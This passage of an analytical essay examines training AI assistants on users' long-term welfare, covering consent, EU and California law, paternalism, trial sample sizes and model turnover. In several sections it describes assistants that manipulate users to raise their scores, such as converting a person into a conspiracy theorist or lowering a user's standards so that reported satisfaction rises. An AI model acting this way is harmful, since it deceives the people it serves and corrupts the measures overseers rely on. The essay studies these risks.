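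The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. The trial by Velez and colleagues weakens that argument, since it tested hidden persuasion for eight weeks on people who had agreed to the possibility. Knowing they were in a study may have made the participants more guarded, but this is a small drawback. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in research is a service to others, so researchers must tell participants about even low risks. A trial of relationship advice would be riskier than either of these experiments and last longer than Facebook's.

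### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats information about health, sex life and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data. A company needs a specific legal ground to use such data, and explicit consent is the obvious one for a trial. Answers to a depression questionnaire would fall into these categories, and so would many conversations about a romance. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amends the AI Act, extends an exception that allows companies to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which is a different purpose from training an assistant to improve users' welfare. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't apply when someone tells a general-purpose assistant about their depression.

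*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make informed decisions, if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban dates from February 2, 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for an assistant trained on outcomes, which could discover a deceptive tactic by itself, as the assistant in Williams's simulations did.

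The Act's *Recital 29* distinguishes harmful manipulation from lawful medical treatment, for example treatment to which the patient has explicitly consented, and from legitimate commercial practices such as advertising. An assistant that openly challenges a user and explains why would probably not count as harmfully manipulative.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis lines. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break every three hours (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* summarizes these duties). Annual reports to the state begin in July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue. According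 to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft also addressed unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use. The final law dropped those provisions. It targets acute dangers and doesn't require operators to check whether their chatbots leave people better or worse off.

### Paternalism and surveillance

Legal permission would not settle whether developers should optimize for later welfare. Anderson and colleagues consider two objections. One is that follow-up data are noisy and sparse, so developers who need a lot of them will be tempted to collect increasingly intimate information. The other is that any measure of later welfare imposes contested values. An assistant trained to raise life satisfaction might talk people out of a hopeless love that they consider worth the pain, and its pushback could become coercive.

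Proponents respond to privacy concerns by saying that participation should be voluntary and data collection minimal. They also point out that providers already optimize for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but data on users' welfare can still do harm because it can reveal sensitive facts, such as that someone is lonely, which a provider doesn't need to know to count return visits.

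Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with their promise to collect minimal data. They want the assistant to detect repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, disrupted sleep or work, and reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern or suggest outside help. This might protect people, but the assistant would have to monitor intimate matters across many conversations, which is far more intrusive than a questionnaire in week 12.

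Randomization can reduce the data researchers need, because they no longer have to record confounders such as a bereavement or a phone call from the other person. Researchers running a trial therefore ask users to accept more experimentation but less surveillance than they would in a study of ordinary logs.

To limit paternalism, Anderson and colleagues rely on the user's choice of role, the assistant's stated reasons and the user's power to overrule it or leave the mode. They also want providers to disclose what each mode is optimized for. They concede that these measures don't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they recommend auditing those choices too.

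### When a user refuses help they would later want

Being able to overrule the assistant protects users when the assistant is wrong about them, but it works less well for someone who rejects a challenge today and would be glad of it in three months. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. If she can always overrule the assistant, she gets the fast food despite her earlier instruction.

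Suppose a challenge would add 10 points to anyone's week-12 score, but 40% of users decline it. Offering the challenge then adds 6 points on average, and a trial can estimate this correctly by comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. But the trial could not show that the people who declined would have gained 10 points, because none of them did the challenge, so overlap fails for them. An assistant that insisted they do it would be guessing its effect on them from the results of more willing users.

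Users could instead decide in advance how persistent the assistant should be. They might ask it to raise a rejected concern once more the next day before dropping it. Researchers could randomize such settings among people who accept all of them. But deciding in advance gives authority to the user's earlier self, who may be wrong. Alice may have recovered since then, or the diet may be making her miserable. Anderson and colleagues leave the final say with the present user. That is defensible, but some people will miss help that they would later have wanted.

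### Judging an assistant by standards it can change

Suppose the assistant does persist, and the user is grateful three months later. It may have been right all along, or it may have changed what the user values. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the score for each step depend on the person's state of mind:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the assistant's action and s′ is the next situation. θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the assistant's actions can change. A developer who adds up the scores over several months must decide which θ to use.

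In one of their examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob would hate this at first and scores the first step at −100, but once he has changed he loves it and scores each later step at +100. If each step counts according to Bob's view at the time, the total is positive from the third step, and the best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

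| Whose standards count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
| The people they might have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
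| The person at each moment, ignoring later effects | Can still reward influence that pays off immediately |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to make that choice |
| Every version the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

A questionnaire in week 12 evaluates the assistant by the preferences users have at that point. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach especially open to manipulation, because the assistant isn't penalized for anything users would have objected to at the start. They say the same of ordinary preference-based training, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

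Relying on what the user wanted at the start also has problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

A longer horizon can expose harm that appears late, such as the distrust that follows clickbait. But it also gives the assistant time to influence users slowly and more time to collect higher scores as a result. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a person would give sufficiently higher scores on average after being changed, an objective that adds up the scores at each moment will favor changing them once the horizon is long enough. Moving from immediate ratings to three-month outcomes could therefore remove one incentive to manipulate users and create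 another.

An invented example shows how this could affect the romance study. Suppose a user's reported satisfaction is

50 + quality of the relationship − standard they hold it to

At the start, the relationship's quality is 50 and the user's standard is 60, so the user reports 40. One assistant helps the user have a frank talk, which raises the quality to 60 and the report to 50. Another persuades the user to expect less, which lowers the standard to 40 and raises the report to 60. Training on the report favors the second assistant, even though it did not improve the relationship.

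Randomization can't fix this problem, because it isn't a form of confounding. A perfect trial would correctly show that the second assistant raises reported satisfaction by 20 points. Asking about regret wouldn't fix it either, because the assistant could also persuade people that they had nothing to regret.

Researchers can look for changed standards by asking people to rate the same fictional relationship at the start and the end. If the fictional relationship's quality is 50, the user would rate it 40 at first. The user would still rate it 40 after the frank talk, but would rate it 60 after learning to expect less. Judging both assistants' users by the same standard reverses the ranking. The first assistant's user scores 50 and the second's scores 40 by the original standard, or 70 and 60 by the lowered one. Records of what people did, such as whether they had the talk or saw their friends,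 would also help, because they depend less on how people judge their lives.

Lower standards aren't always a sign of manipulation, since a perfectionist who learns to expect less of a partner may be much better off. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose case has the same mathematics as a different story in which the assistant's influence can seem desirable. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, because the scores alone don't show this.

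Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test that avoids some of these judgments. A policy π passes if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant:

expected score under R_θ with π ≥ expected score under R_θ with no assistant, for every θ

A trial could approximate this by requiring a new regime to do better than the ordinary assistant when judged by the standards people held at enrollment and also by those they hold in week 12. The first assistant in the example would pass. But this test covers only two versions of each person, and when the two disagree completely, as Bob's do, it would prevent the assistant from doing anything.

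It is unclear how easily assistants change people's standards. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden arguments moved views on basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden arguments were brief, and 40% of the people assigned to receive them never encountered the subject. Users who want advice raise the subject themselves, so their conversations may be more like the openly persuasive one. In a related test, participants had an incentive to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favorably. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. These were opinions on public questions, which may be easier or harder to change than what someone expects from a partner.

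The same uncertainty affects consent at each stage. A user who agrees in week 8 to continue may do so partly because the assistant has made them fond of it. At enrollment, researchers could ask users which changes in themselves they would welcome and which would make them want to stop, then show them those answers whenever they are asked to renew consent.

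## Sample size, delay and model turnover

A developer with users' consent would still have to decide how many people to enroll, which depends on the smallest effect the trial should be able to detect. In the trials of general-purpose assistants, most measured effects on welfare were about 0.1 standard deviations or less. In the romance study, where scores have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is two points out of 100.

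### How many people to enroll

A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect. To compare two equal groups, they then need

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.1, this gives 1,568 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

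Suppose the developer wants to compare two second replies for users who are stuck after a challenge. The trial needs 1,568 of these users for each reply, or 3,136 in total. If half of the challenged users get stuck, 6,272 people must start with a challenge. The trial randomly assigns an equal number to start with reassurance, so it must enroll 12,544 people, or 15,680 if a fifth of them drop out.

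The developer could halve these numbers by pooling stuck users from both first replies, but this assumes that the second reply has the same effect in each group. In the worked example, a challenge in week 4 helped stuck users by 4 points after reassurance and by 26 after an earlier challenge, so a pooled estimate would have been wrong for both groups. Testing the assumption by looking for a difference of 0.1 between the two effects takes twice as many people as estimating them separately. The developer could also start everyone with a challenge and randomize only the stuck users. This also needs 6,272 people and avoids the assumption, but it can't compare the first replies.

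| Question, for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations | People to enroll | If a fifth drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Which first reply is better, averaged over random second replies? | 3,136 | 3,920 |
| Which second reply is better for stuck users, pooling both first replies? | 6,272 | 7,840 |
| Which of two whole regimes with different first replies is better? | 6,272 | 7,840 |
| Which second reply is better for users stuck after a challenge? | 12,544 | 15,680 |
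| Does the second reply's effect on stuck users depend on the first reply? | 25,088 | 31,360 |

Work on a cancer trial provides a check on this arithmetic. *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pilot SMART with 48 patients and examines how large a full trial would have to be to compare two whole regimes with different first treatments. The pilot offered self-help programs with different amounts of support, and only patients who had not responded after six weeks were randomized again. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a standard calculator gave a sample size of 1,232 people, including an allowance for 13% dropout.

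The formula above gives nearly the same answer. Two separate groups would need 784 people in total. In the SMART, only half of the nonresponders in each arm follow the regime of interest, so the total is multiplied by 2 − p, where p is the share who respond. With p at 61.5%, the total is 1,086 people, or 1,227 after allowing for dropout.

Petrakos and colleagues also simulated 1,000 trials at each sample size, using models fitted to the pilot data, and counted how often the trials detected the difference. This method gave an estimate of 1,300 to 1,400 people. For a difference of 0.1, both estimates would be about four times as large, roughly 4,900 to 5,600. This is still well below the 15,680 needed for the question about users stuck after a challenge. That question uses only a quarter of the people enrolled, while a comparison of whole regimes also uses the people who respond to their first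 treatment.

A developer may not need 80% power just to choose between two harmless replies. With 392 stuck users per reply, a quarter of the number above, the better reply would have the higher average about 92% of the time. That trial would enroll 3,136 people. The 80% standard matters when the developer wants to show that the better reply really helps, or when one reply costs more or carries more risk.

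### More decisions and finer rules

Each further decision point quadruples the required enrollment if half of the users are still stuck and the trial again splits them between two replies. Finding the best third reply for people stuck after two challenges would require enrolling about 50,000 people, and a trial with ten decision points would require 822 million. Petrakos and colleagues say most SMARTs stop at two stages for the same basic reason, because the number of possible treatment sequences grows quickly and leaves few people in each.

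Finer tailoring needs similarly large samples. A developer might ask whether a second challenge works differently for stuck users who live alone. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effect for them and the effect for other stuck users would take about 50,000 people if half of users live alone, and about 78,000 if a fifth do. A Q-learning analysis of a smaller trial could suggest a rule that takes living alone into account, but could not confirm it.

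University trials are much smaller. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* examined 80 SMARTs and found a median of 360 participants in completed trials. With the romance study's design, a trial of that size would assign 45 stuck users to each reply that follows a challenge. That is enough to detect a difference of about 12 points, but not 2. With 2,876 participants, the size of the largest trial, the same design could detect a difference of about 4 points.

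Clinical researchers often keep their trials small by planning to detect only larger effects at the first stage. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes* planned for a difference of 0.63 standard deviations between two diets and needed 82 people. *Remote Access to Urinary Incontinence Treatments for Women Veterans* planned for 0.40 to 0.45 in its first stage, which required up to 200 people, and recruited 286 to allow for dropout. Petrakos and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that 96% of published SMART protocols based their sample size only on comparisons within one stage. Most of these trials therefore did not plan for enough people to compare whole regimes, which is the main reason to run a SMART.

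### What limits a large provider

Even a provider with a billion users might not be able to recruit 15,680 people to study a narrow question, because it needs users who have a suitable problem, agree to take part and answer months later. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In the persuasion trial by Velez and colleagues, fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled. If one in a hundred of a billion users had a suitable problem and they enrolled at that rate, the trial would get only about 8,900 people. A provider would probably enroll a larger share by inviting people inside an app they already use.

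Missing answers are a more serious problem, because a larger trial doesn't remove the bias they cause. In the earlier survey example, a challenge appeared to add 7.5 points only because many of the challenged users who did badly didn't answer. Even if 65% of those users answered, and 80% of everyone else, a challenge would still appear to add about 1.5 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect the trial was designed to detect. Enrolling a million people would only make the false result look more certain. The provider would do better to spend money on reaching the people who didn't answer than on enrolling more.

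Noisy answers also raise the number of people needed. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If a single question has a reliability of 0.5, the trial needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure, or about 25,000 before allowing for dropout. Asking the same question at enrollment can offset some of this increase. If first and last scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first score reduces the required number by 36%.

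The direct cost would be modest for a provider. At $30 per person for completing all the questionnaires, payments to participants would total about $470,000 for a trial of 15,680 people, compared with about $11,000 for the median university SMART. Staff, privacy protection and follow-up calls would add to the cost.

Incentives may limit a provider more than cost does. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. If a welfare trial found that the best regime helps people resolve a problem and leave, a provider that earns money from use would have to choose between that regime and its revenue. This possibility gives providers a reason not to run the trial, or to choose an outcome unlikely to conflict with use.

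### When the model changes during the trial

Enrolling more users doesn't shorten the wait for a late outcome. If the second randomization takes place in week 4 and the final questionnaire comes six months later, each participant takes seven months to finish. Wang, Cheng and Wahed note that SMARTs usually take longer than trials with one randomization. Their paper, *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes* (2025), develops tests that let researchers stop early if one regime is clearly better. Stopping early helps when patients join over several years and early results can spare later patients the worse treatment. But a provider might enroll everyone within a week, and then almost all the outcomes would arrive at about the same time, so stopping early would save little.

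The developer may replace the model during the wait for outcomes. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show how often this could happen. A trial that enrolled everyone on April 16, 2026, the day Claude Opus 4.7 became generally available, would have collected its final outcomes six months later, on October 16.

| Launch | Date in 2026 | Weeks into the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 0 |
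| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 6 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 11 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 14 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 20 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 24 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 25 |

Eight more models launched before the outcomes were due, including three newer versions of Opus. A trial using Fable 5 would have been interrupted, because Anthropic suspended access to the model three days after launch and didn't restore it until July 1.

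An old model stays available for a time after a new release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed available to developers for about a year. A researcher could therefore use one version throughout a six-month trial. But participants would miss improvements that other users received, and some might switch to a newer assistant. The model might also be close to retirement when the results were ready. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, although it has committed to preserving the models' weights.

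Ordinary users have less control over which version they get. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that when the company removed GPT‑5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. A model can also change without getting a new name. In February, OpenAI updated GPT‑5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured and improve its answers to people seeking advice. Such a change could alter the difference between reassuring and challenging a user, which is what the romance study would test.

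The trial can remain valid through model updates if both groups always receive the same model and only their instructions differ. Each update then affects both groups, and the comparison estimates the average effect of the instructions across the models people used. Researchers should record the model version used in every conversation, because this average may not apply to a later model.

### What could carry over to a new model

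A developer will want to use the learned rule with models that didn't exist during the trial. How well this works probably depends on how closely the rule is tied to the old model.

A rule about timing is the most likely to keep working when a new model replaces the old one. "Change your approach if the same worry returns after four weeks" depends mainly on how people respond to repetition, which a new model doesn't change. A rule about style, such as challenging stuck users, also depends on the new model's challenges being about as gentle and well judged as the old model's. The exact wording of an instruction is less likely to carry over, because a new model may interpret it more forcefully.

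Technical settings may not carry over to a new model at all. Researchers would have to train a new steering vector, like the one in Kirk's trial, for each model, though the finding that moderate friendliness appealed most might still hold. Developers can also lose access to a setting. According to Anthropic's *模型弃用*, a Chinese version of its deprecations page, models from Opus 4.7 onward reject custom values for temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, so a rule that adjusted temperature would stop working.

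None of the long trials described earlier applied a learned rule to a second model, so this order is a prediction. Developers could begin to test it within days by giving the old and new models the same few hundred saved conversations, once with the instruction to reassure and once with the instruction to challenge. Raters who didn't know which model wrote each reply would score how challenging and how harsh it was. If the models' replies differed noticeably, developers would have to revise the instruction or treat the rule as untested. Anderson and colleagues similarly recommend that providers rerun the same well-being evaluations after major updates to see whether the model has become more or less willing to disagree.

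The developer would also need new follow-up data, because models that give similar replies can still lead to different outcomes. It could keep randomizing a small share of consenting users indefinitely and combine each model's results with those for earlier models. Suppose the old model's trial had 1,568 people per group, the new model's has 400, and the true effect typically differs between models by about 0.05 standard deviations. The combined estimate for the new model would then be as precise as one from a new trial with about 930 people per group. How much the earlier data help depends on how much effects vary between models, which the developer could learn only by repeating the trial with several of them.

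### How much to learn from late outcomes

The least demanding way to use late outcomes is to learn a few choices at a few points, such as whether to reassure or challenge a user both now and in week 4. About 12,500 people with final outcomes would be enough to answer one second-stage question, and fewer would be enough if the developer only needs to make a reasonable choice. A rule about timing or style may still apply after the model is replaced.

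Anderson and colleagues propose a more ambitious option, a predictive model (also called a value model) that estimates the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. But the choice of reply explains very little of the variation in outcomes. If two replies are equally common and their effects differ by 0.1 standard deviations, the choice between them accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in later scores. The rest comes from people's health, work, temperament and luck, some of which the model can infer from what they write. A value model could therefore predict welfare quite well without being able to identify which reply helps.

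To estimate roughly how much data this would take, suppose all the measurable features of the replies together explain 0.25% of the variation in outcomes. In an ordinary linear regression, estimating p features from n people adds an error of about p/n of the variation. The regression therefore predicts better than a model that ignores the replies only when p/n is below 0.0025, so n must be more than 400 times p. With 100 features, the developer would need at least 40,000 people just to match the model that ignores the replies. A pretrained language model might describe replies better and need fewer people. Its training data should include randomized replies to avoid confounding. Before using it, the developer should also check that it predicts the difference between groups in trials left out of its training data.

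The most demanding option is to train the whole assistant directly on late outcomes. Each round of training changes the model, and importance weights soon become unusable over long conversations, so the next round needs outcomes from people who have talked to the changed model. If outcomes are measured after six months, ten rounds would take five years.

| What the developer learns | People with late outcomes | Minimum time | After a new model arrives |
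|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices at two decision points | About 12,500 for one second-stage question | About seven months | Check that the instructions still produce similar replies, then confirm with a smaller trial |
| A value model for whole conversations | Probably at least 40,000, with randomized replies | Six months, plus trials to check its predictions | Check its predictions on the new model's replies |
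| All of the assistant's behavior | A new group for every round of training | Six months per round | Much of the training must start again |

A developer could shorten full training by using a value model as the immediate reward. This carries the same risk as training on any other surrogate, and the developer might not discover a mistake until outcomes arrived six months later.
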